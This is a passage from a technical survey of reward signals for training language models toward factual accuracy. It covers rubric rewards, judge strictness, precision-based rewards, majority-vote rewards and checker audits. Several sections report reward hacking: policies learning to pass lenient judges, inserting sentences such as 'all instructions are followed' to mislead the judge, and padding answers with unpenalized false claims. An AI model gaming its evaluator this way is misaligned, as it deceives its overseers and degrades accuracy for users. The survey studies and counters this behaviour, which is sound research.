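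They built this for safety, where a judge can decide most of the propositions just by reading the answer. It could decide "The answer gives a birthplace" the same way. "The answer gives the correct birthplace" is also a yes-or-no proposition, but the judge has to rely on its memory again to decide it. Fitting the weights cannot correct a wrong verdict, because a weight only sets how much the verdict counts.

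In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality. GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied all the judgments by comparing pairs of answers on one principle at a time. Separate scores let a developer decide whether politeness can make up for factual errors. If an answer scores 0.9 on eleven principles and 0.1 on factuality, its average is 0.83, but a reward equal to its lowest score would be 0.1.

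In these experiments, seven ways of combining the scores produced about equally good models, and people preferred a Llama-2 model trained on combined scores to one trained with a single preference model. But Williams measured preferences, and two models can be equally popular while one makes more false statements.

When Williams fitted the weights to human choices, the principle against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts) got a negative weight because people had preferred the more sycophantic answers. With separate scores, a developer can set that weight by hand without collecting new labels, though the weighted scores then predict the raters' choices slightly less well.

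### Rubrics that contain the facts

A rubric solves part of the evidence problem by writing the facts into the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model turn the reference answer to each question into a rubric, usually of seven or eight items. If cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 when it does not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

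$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With a single criterion, "the answer matches the reference", this is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer gives a full correction of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units (milliequivalents) but recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric requires both the formula and the dose of 150, so the judge doesn't have to know either. It has two essential criteria weighted 1 each, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, an optional one weighted 0.3, and one for avoiding a pitfall weighted 0.9, for a total of 5.3.

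An answer that applies the formula to the patient's data correctly but then recommends all 780 units without a warning earns 1 for the formula and 0.7 for the patient's data, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A dose five times too high loses the points for the dose but doesn't cancel the points earned elsewhere. Since GRPO compares answers with one another, this answer would even get a positive advantage if the others in its group scored lower.

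Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows scores on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians. In the three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up scores for each criterion.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
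|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Gupta and Joshi cite the drop from 35.9 to 32.0 as evidence that a rubric can add errors. The original results support this, but they also show that the size of the drop depends on the rubric writer. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2, presumably because GPT-4o already had more medical knowledge. HealthBench scores also reflect completeness and communication, so none of these figures is a measure of factual accuracy.

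A fixed list of generic criteria for every question, such as "contains correct information", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing specific requirements. A generic criterion about correctness also contains no facts, a weakness it shares with constitutions.

Errors in a rubric can do more damage than missing criteria. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with negated criteria reduced a score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it gradually.

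### When the judge credits too much

Even a good rubric needs a judge that applies it strictly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit on 300 test questions and had three frontier models from different companies judge the same criteria. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

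With GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Gupta and Joshi repeat the medical figures in their survey. These percentages leave out criteria the policy had already met, so they describe what it was learning at that moment rather than the share of all credits that were wrong. By the end, it was mostly learning how to pass the judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions, with no upward trend.

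The three models are a stronger reference than the training judge, but they can make the same mistakes, and each configuration was trained only once. Results on HealthBench give some independent support. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training.

The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

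- The judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them.
- It read into the answer something that the answer only implied.
- It accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

One important criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires the answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose, so an answer can meet it only partly. A lenient judge that credits the calculation alone raises the reward for the answer recommending an overdose from 0.32 to 0.45. The better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many such mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but with nearly the same proportions of each kind. Splitting compound criteria into single ones seems likely to help, but it would not stop a judge from accepting the wrong specific claim.

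Some policies learn cruder tricks. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a study of training models to follow complex instructions, answers began to include sentences such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers added two criteria for detecting such tricks to every rubric, and report that this solved the problem in their experiments. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a policy begins to exploit them.

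Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample ten answers and compare the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the two probabilities converge. With the weak judge, the convergence stopped or reversed in the middle of training while the reward was still rising. In every run, the turning point came within 100 steps of the best score from the three frontier models. A developer could use this sign to decide when to stop training, but it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it is little help in detecting errors the rubric doesn't cover.

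### When the rubric leaves out the errors

A different weakness appeared with the strong judge. On medical questions, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% of prompts without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

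The rubrics explain much of this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the absence of something bad or on a check that a statement was true. Adding a false sentence that no criterion penalizes doesn't lower the score and might raise it. Under Binary RAR, by contrast, an extra claim could never raise the score. Over training, answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims, but the study did not isolate the cause.

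Good negative criteria are hard to write. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer but can hardly list every false statement a policy might make. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect the model writing the rubrics could not predict the mistakes that mattered.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step and scores all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria. This should reduce the reward the policy gets from following one fixed template. But the remaining criteria all come from the original rubric, so a false statement that the full rubric doesn't cover still goes unpenalized.

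### Adding precision to the rubric

FORK, the reward that Ryu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, treats the rubric score as recall and adds a measure of precision. A judge divides the answer into units of about one sentence, decides whether each is factually correct, and matches the units to the criteria they help meet. Each criterion is worth one point, divided among its units, so three sentences that say the same thing get a third of a point each. A unit counts as necessary if its total reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, and recall, R, is the weighted share of criteria met. The basic version of the reward is 2PR/(P + R), the same combination as in F₁@K.

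If a ten-sentence answer meets 60% of the rubric and four of its sentences are both necessary and correct, its FORK reward is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48. Suppose the policy then adds ten more sentences, one of which is useful and raises coverage to 70%. A plain rubric reward would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, but the FORK reward falls to 0.37 because precision drops to 5/20.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded all the answers, rated factual correctness from 1 to 7 and compared each answer with the starting model's without seeing a rubric. The "generic criteria" run added two criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct and supported.

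| Training | Rubric coverage | Precision | Factual correctness | Length, start = 1 | Win rate against start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 4.90 | 1.0 | – |
| Plain rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.77 | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| Rubric with generic criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.76 | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 4.81 | 1.5 | 68.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 10.6% as the win rate of the original reward, but in the full results that figure belongs to a variant that adds new criteria during training.)

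The generic criteria are the most direct test here of a written principle about truth. Telling the judge that every claim must be correct did not change factual correctness. One reason may be that this single criterion competes with many that reward extra content. FORK applies almost the same standard to each sentence and lets errors reduce the whole reward, which preserved most of the factual correctness lost under the plain reward.

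The FORK policy roughly preserved factual correctness, rating slightly below the starting model. It won comparisons mainly because its answers were more complete without being padded. The judge that checked the sentences during training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had no documents and relied on what it had learned in its own training. On a sample of 40 answers, its correctness verdicts correlated at about 0.7 with those of three frontier models. A policy trained with a simpler reward, based on whether the judge preferred the new answer to the starting model's, had a win rate of 65.4%, close to FORK's, but met only 27.5% of the rubric. So the precision term's particular contribution was to remove padding while keeping the coverage.

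### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Both companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, which cover accuracy as well as harm. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. When Anthropic announced the document, it said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers.

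Those rankings resemble the judge's choices in 2022. If the ranking model works from the constitution alone, it can reward an answer for admitting doubt, but it can only use its own knowledge to judge whether the doubt was warranted. Anthropic does not say whether the model is also given sources or reference answers, or how much the rankings for honesty count in training.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, tells models to avoid factual errors and to express uncertainty where it matters. It also ranks outcomes roughly from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Without the hedged answers, this is the order used in three-valued rewards, which score a right answer highest, abstaining next and a wrong answer lowest. But the order does not determine the confidence threshold for guessing, which can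 be anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on the sizes of the three rewards. Two models could both follow the order while one guesses at almost every question and the other declines most of them.

*Deliberative Alignment*, from December 2024, is the most detailed public account of an OpenAI specification being used as a reward. A judge that was given the relevant policy text graded the answers, but those policies concerned safety. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 names fewer hallucinations as a training goal, both when the model can browse the web and when it answers from memory, but doesn't describe the reward used. Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec explains how a checker would determine whether a claim is true, or compares a model's accuracy with and without training on the document.

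## Agreement as the reward: logical consistency and majority vote

A program can ask a model the same question several times, or in several ways, and reward answers that are consistent with each other. This doesn't rely on a judge's memory of the facts, as grading against only a written principle does, or on finding a document that contains them, as claim checking does. It also needs no answer key, so any list of questions can serve as training data. However, false answers can also be consistent with each other, so the program can end up rewarding them.

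### Three kinds of agreement

The simplest test checks whether the policy gives the same answer when it is asked one question several times. A second test rewords the question, so that "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" and "What is Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace?" should get the same answer. A third checks whether different statements are logically consistent. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and if a premise is true, so is whatever follows from it.

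Models can fail the logical test even on simple facts. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters whose answers affirmed both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not. Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that birds have wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings.

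Failing any of these tests reveals an error, as a contradiction within one answer does, but a policy that consistently gives the wrong birthplace passes all three.

Rewording a question can expose answers that depend on a particular phrase, but the evidence for using this as a reward is mixed. One method takes the most common answer to a reworded question as the label for the original. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with plain voting by training three models on mathematics. The smallest model averaged 34.7% over nine benchmarks with rewording and 32.6% with plain voting, while the other two scored slightly lower with rewording. They argue that rewording usually only delays the problem, because a misleading shortcut can eventually spread to every version of a question.

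### Why consistency does not single out the truth

Suppose a model answers ten yes/no questions and the negation of each. Its 20 answers can form 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns. Requiring opposite answers to each question and its negation leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. These are all equally consistent, but only one is entirely correct, and another is wrong on every question.

Each known answer halves the number of patterns that remain, so three known answers leave 128. Rules that connect the statements can make a known answer far more informative. If the first statement implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on to the tenth, only 11 patterns are consistent. Learning that the first statement is true then settles all ten, while learning that the tenth is true rules out only the pattern in which all ten are false.

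In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) tried this on Macaw's answers to more than 12,000 yes/no questions about 85 animals and plants. Macaw accepted nearly all the true statements but also many false ones, such as "a poodle is a bathroom." A program compared the answers with 2,612 rules, such as "a bird is not a fish," and changed answers to reduce conflicts with the rules, while giving weight to the model's confidence in its original answers.

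The share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that are accepted, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. In one case, the model had accepted both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have contradicted its answer that a pine is a tree, so the program rejected "vertebrate".

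This shows that consistency can improve accuracy when most of the connected answers are right. But much of the information came from outside the model. People had selected and checked the rules, and the researchers used 1,072 labelled facts to set the weight of each type of rule. The method also turned some right answers into wrong ones. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats have tails and catch mice, and the program reversed the correct answer based on several such clues.

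When a person corrected the false beliefs (about six on average) after the first tenth of the questions, final accuracy and consistency each rose by two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

*BeliefBank* left the model itself unchanged. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, instead trained Macaw to obey the rules. Take the rule that flowers are mortal. If the model gives probability a to "a daffodil is a flower" and b to "a daffodil is mortal", it breaks the rule with probability a(1 − b), treating the two as independent. The training loss is

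$$L = -\ln\left[1 - a(1-b)\right]$$

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the loss is 0.99. Raising b to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.09, but so does lowering a to about 0.13, which makes the model deny that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge that this loss alone can harm factual accuracy, so they add the known fact that a daffodil is a flower. Both statements must then be true, so the loss becomes −ln(ab), and the model can reduce it only by raising the two probabilities.

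The training facts covered seven animals and plants, and the test facts covered 85. The table shows the results when training included the rules' premises but not their conclusions.

| Training | F1, all facts | F1, conclusions | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.90 | 83% |
| Facts only | 0.03 | 0.01 | 72% |
| Facts and rules | 0.96 | 0.98 | 99% |

The middle row shows that a consistency score can reveal little about how useful a model is. About 90% of the facts were labelled false, so the model learned to reject almost everything. This made it nearly useless, but it still satisfied 72% of the rules that applied. With a tenth of all the facts available, including conclusions, training on rules made the model more consistent than training on facts alone (93% against 90%) but slightly less accurate (0.89 against 0.91). With three quarters of the facts, training on rules had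 no advantage on either measure.

### Looking for truth without labels

For most subjects, nobody has a tidy set of rules. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use negation alone. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It records the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while reading, and trains a small classifier called a probe on them. If the probe gives probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two versions are true, the loss is

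$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the model's direct answers. The loss stays the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

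Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise the objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question mentions an animal, let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the others. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. A probe that detects mentions of animals therefore satisfies the objective perfectly, as does one that detects truth. This is another form of the earlier argument that counted consistent patterns.

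The proof allows any probe, whereas CCS uses a simple one that can pick up only features that stand out in the activations. CCS could therefore still find truth, since truth may be the feature that stands out most. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant word, "banana" or "shed", to the end of each text, and the probe often learned to tell the words apart. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn her opinion. These experiments show that the loss cannot distinguish truth from a more prominent feature, but they don't show that models lack a representation of truth.

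Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) asks for more than agreement between pairs. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It looks for a set of labels from which the model can predict each label after seeing all the others. If yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, the score is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

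The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples and adds more one at a time. It gives each new example the label to which the model assigns the higher probability, then repairs any contradictions. It usually keeps only changes that raise the score, but early on it sometimes accepts a worse set of labels to avoid getting stuck. Labelling facts "true" and myths "false" scores well because the model can recognize the pattern and continue it, which it can't do with random labels. Labelling everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the score includes the penalty for contradictions.

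Wen and colleagues tested ICM's labels on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. A model fine-tuned on these labels judged answers about as accurately as one fine-tuned on the benchmark's human-made labels. This supports the unsupervised approach more strongly than the CCS results do, because a method that only collected popular beliefs should do badly on such questions. However, writers have publicly debunked many of these misconceptions, and the benchmark has been available since 2021, so the result is weaker evidence about how the method handles errors that few people have corrected in print.

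According to the paper, ICM can only bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model. It failed, for example, to produce labels that reflected an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun. So if a model represents a popular belief more clearly than the fact, nothing in the score favours the fact. The paper also reports that ICM can't handle long texts, because it needs to fit many examples into one prompt.

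### How a majority vote strengthens a mistake

These methods produce labels once, while a majority-vote reward recalculates them at every step from the policy's own samples, so each update affects the next vote.

Suppose that a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one common misconception the other 60%. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are right:

$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32$$

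The vote is therefore right less often than a single answer. More samples make it less accurate, and a vote among 25 answers is right only 15% of the time. In a typical group of five, with two right answers and three wrong ones, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of −1.22 and each wrong one 0.82. This makes the misconception more common, so the next vote is even more likely to choose it.

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, prove where this leads when there are only two possible answers. If C of K samples are right, the probability p of a right answer changes at a rate proportional to

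$$p(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}\left(C-\tfrac{K}{2}\right)\frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

The sign is positive when right answers win the vote and negative when they lose. The expected value is negative when p is below 1/2 and positive when p is above 1/2. In the example it is −0.13, and at p = 0.6 it would be 0.13. Accuracy therefore moves away from 1/2, towards 0 or 1. The proof treats each question separately, averages over random sampling and leaves out the KL penalty.

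When more than two answers are possible, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the samples. If it appears 40% of the time and six different errors appear 10% of the time each, it will usually win. The danger in voting is a single popular error, which a policy may not have even if its error rate is high.

When two answers are almost equally likely, chance in sampling also affects which one training favors. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one ten-option MMLU-Pro question at a time until one option reached a probability of 95%. In the sets where training continued past that point, none of the 1,792 questions that had reached 95% later switched to another option.

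They show that the outcome depends on a brief competition between the top two answers at the start of training. In the simplest version, the runner-up's chance of winning is the probability that a standard normal random number exceeds the leader's initial lead, measured in units of sampling noise. This chance is 50% for a tie and 16% for a lead of one unit. In a real network, lowering the probability of a third option can also shift the probabilities of the top two. After measuring these side effects, they predicted the winners before training more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. Of the 500 questions they used for their smallest Qwen model, 113 had a wrong leader and a right runner-up. Sampling noise can make the right answer win on those questions, but it can equally make a wrong answer win where the right one starts slightly ahead.

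### What happened in training

Majority-vote training often works well. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it as *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). When they trained a mathematics model on questions from the AIME 2024 competition, only 37% of the vote labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still correctly gets a reward of 0.

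Even if 92% of the rewards are correct, training can still reinforce false answers. Suppose that 16 samples give 15 different birthdays for an obscure scientist, all wrong, with one date appearing twice. The vote chooses that date. The other 14 answers correctly get 0, so 88% of the rewards are right. But GRPO gives each copy of the repeated date an advantage of 2.65 and each of the other answers −0.38, so training reinforces only the repeated wrong date.

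In another run of majority-vote training, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps while the measured reward rose. The measured reward reflects only how much the policy's samples agree, so it rises as they converge on any answer, even a wrong one. Yang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems by majority vote. The labels became less accurate late in training, and the model finished about 22 points lower on a mathematics test than the same model trained on another model's votes.

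### Why wrong votes can cancel out

The two-answer proof predicts that questions with a wrong majority will only get worse, which makes the success of majority voting hard to explain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that it is a mistake to look at one question at a time. A training step adds up the changes computed from hundreds of questions and applies the total to one set of parameters. In their measurements, a question's own samples accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

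A single wrong label therefore does little harm. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels in a batch push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred identical pushes add up to a hundred times one push, compared with about ten times for a hundred unrelated pushes of the same size.

The paper turns this into a formula. Let B be the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with wrong labels. Let ρ_g measure how far the correct updates point in a common direction, with 0 meaning that they are unrelated, and let ρ_e measure the same for the errors. If s_g and s_e are the typical sizes of a correct update and an error, the sideways error, as a fraction of the correct total, is

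$$R = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}}$$

The table gives the results when 30% of the questions have wrong labels, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority.

| Questions per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors with a common direction (ρ_e = 0.02) |
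|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches wash out unrelated errors, but they never bring the other column below 0.30.

Wilson and colleagues tested majority voting by recording how each answer from five models would change the model's parameters. They then compared the total update under vote labels with the total under correct labels. After correcting for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on every model. The errors from voting were about as unrelated as those from a random reward.

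In an artificial test, reward errors did more harm when they followed a common rule. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Reversing the same share according to answer length reduced the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one from 1 to 0.29. When about 31% were reversed this way, the update pointed slightly away from the correct one.

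Training partly confirmed the argument. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. A method that only reinforced existing majorities could not have corrected so many.

Training on correct answers still worked better than training on votes. On a set of 500 problems, a vote of 64 samples was right 74.7% of the time before training, 77.2% after training on votes and 84.5% after training on correct answers. The gains for a single answer were much closer, at 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. Training on votes thus mainly taught the model to give its majority answer on the first try. Doubling the batch did not close the gap, which suggests that small errors accumulate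 over many steps. Measured over nine steps, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

These findings can be reconciled with the collapses, because Wilson and colleagues drew varied questions and analysed only 20 steps, while Hwang and colleagues trained repeatedly on one question or a small set. Wilson and colleagues expect problems when questions are repeated in training or when many people share a misconception. Fresh questions and current votes help for the same reason. Labels produced in advance by the starting model were almost as accurate as current votes but gave a much less useful update.

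### Adding a second voter or an outside check

One repair is to take the vote from a different model. In Yang and colleagues' method, two models answer each question, and each earns a reward for matching the other's most common answer. If their chances of being right are p_A and p_B, their theory predicts that both converge on the right answer when

$$p_A + p_B > 1$$

In the running example, a policy with a 40% chance of being right would learn the truth from a partner with a 70% chance. If the partner also had a 40% chance, both would learn the misconception.

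The second model therefore needs different weaknesses from the first. When two models from different families answered mathematics problems, exactly one was right 29–31% of the time, compared with 19–25% for two copies of the same model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.4% over seven benchmarks before training, 54.9% after training on its own votes, and 58.3% after training with a Llama model that saw reworded questions. Training on correct answers gave 57.9%.

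A second model can still share the first one's mistakes. *JURY-RL* instead takes the policy's most common answer and uses software to try to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, every sample with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Because only the most common answer is checked, each question needs one proof attempt rather than one for each answer.

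When the proof fails, the method gives the majority answer a reward close to zero and compares the remaining answers with one another. Suppose five of eight samples agree, two give a second answer and one gives a third. With the paper's settings, the rewards are about −0.002 for the majority answer, 0.108 for the second and −0.204 for the third. Training therefore favours the second answer, even though the method hasn't verified it either.

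The table gives average scores over the same nine benchmarks, most of them in mathematics and code.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof, otherwise no reward | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| *JURY-RL* | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Correct answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

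Under the researchers' formula, rewarding an unverified majority is identical to plain voting, because the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. The researchers read the third row as evidence that this reward is harmful, but the seven-point gap on Qwen2.5-7B must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. A gap this large between identical rewards makes the method's 2.5-point lead over plain voting on this model less certain, although it led on all three models.

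The outside check is also imperfect, because software must first translate the question and answer into formal language and can translate them wrongly. On the training set, the check passed 88.0% of the correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it passed were correct. A judge accepted 96.1% of the correct answers, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but gives more weight to answers verified with outside tools, such as by running code. This can help a correct minority answer win. For example, if two sampled answers are Paris, three are New York, and only Paris is verified, doubling the weight of verified answers gives Paris four votes to three.

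### What carries over to recalled facts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where many wrong answers result from slips that vary between samples. Factual errors can vary less. A policy trained on text that often repeats a popular misconception may give it in most samples, and so may a second model trained on similar text. For obscure facts, the guesses may scatter, as in the birthday example above, so the vote picks one almost at random.

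Training on other questions may also be less effective at correcting wrong majority answers when the questions are factual. Practice on one algebra problem can improve the method a model uses on another, but learning where Ma was born gives it no information about where another cellist was born. Training on facts could still teach general habits, such as considering alternatives before answering, which would help when the policy knows a fact but recalls it unreliably.

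Hwang and colleagues' work on MMLU-Pro comes closer to testing factual answers, since many of the benchmark's questions require knowledge. It shows that a wrong option can become the lasting majority answer. But they studied how one option comes to win the vote among at most ten, and did not measure whether training improved overall factual accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested their models on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Training on its own votes lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 25.8% to 23.7%, while training with the second model raised it to 31.3%. GPQA has few questions, and the training used only mathematics problems.

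The most direct evidence comes from 2023, when training on Tian and colleagues' graded agreement score made the claims in new biographies more accurate on average. The team fixed the answer pairs before training, so the trained policy's mistakes could not affect later labels. That is a practical reason to prefer fixed labels for facts, even though fresh labels worked better in Wilson and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

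Lean cannot prove where someone was born, but a search can look for evidence instead. A program could sample eight answers, search only for evidence about the most common one, and reward it only if a document supports it. This would take one check per question instead of as many as eight. If the search finds no support, the safer choice for facts is to give no reward, because there is no more reason to believe the second most common birthplace than the first.

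## Measuring how often the checker is wrong, and how often people are

Before training, a developer can measure a checker's errors by having it grade answers that people have also graded. The labelling takes a few days, and the comparison shows how much of the reward would go to wrong answers.

### An audit before training

The policy about to be trained answers a few hundred questions from the training set. People label each answer right or wrong without seeing the checker's verdict, and then the checker grades the same answers. Suppose 200 of the answers are correct and 200 are wrong.

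| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 200 correct answers | 170 | 30 |
| 200 wrong answers | 20 | 180 |

The false-negative rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the false-positive rate is 20/200, or 10%. Gupta and Joshi combine the two into a single number:

$$J = 1 - 0.10 - 0.15 = 0.75$$

J is also the gap between the checker's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, here 85% and 10%. A checker that accepts answers at random has no gap, so its J is 0.

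With 200 wrong answers, the 95% margin of error on the false-positive rate is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 4 percentage points. The margin for J is about 6 points. Even if the checker had accepted none of the 200 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%.

The share of rewarded answers that are wrong depends on how often the policy is right, as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and 85% of correct ones. If 20% of the policy's answers are correct, 1,000 answers include 200 correct ones, of which the checker accepts 170, and 800 wrong ones, of which it accepts 80. So 80 of the 250 rewarded answers, or 32%, are wrong. The share would be 11% for a policy that is right half the time, and 69% for one that is right 5% of the time, as a small model may be on obscure facts.

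J, the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, doesn't show how many of the checker's rewards go to wrong answers. If a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 25% of the wrong ones would give half of its rewards to wrong answers. Its J is 0.75. A checker that accepts 75% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones has the same J but would reward no wrong answers. An audit should therefore report both acceptance rates.

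The choice of sample can distort the rates. Finding 200 correct answers from the 20% policy requires labelling about 1,000, so a developer might label 200 accepted and 200 rejected answers instead. The accepted group would contain about 64 wrong answers and the rejected group about 192, so the measured false-positive rate would be 64/256, or 25%, when the true rate is 10%. The developer can correct this by weighting each group by its share of all answers.

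Using several answers to the same question also reduces precision, because the checker tends to make the same mistake on all of them. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to one question. At that level, 200 answers to 25 questions provide about as much information as 42 answers to separate questions, and the 4-point margin of error grows to 9 points.

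An audit also goes out of date as the policy changes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. A developer should therefore repeat the audit on fresh answers during training.

### Finding the cause of an error

An error can start in the reference answer, in the extraction of the policy's answer, in the evidence or in the judge.

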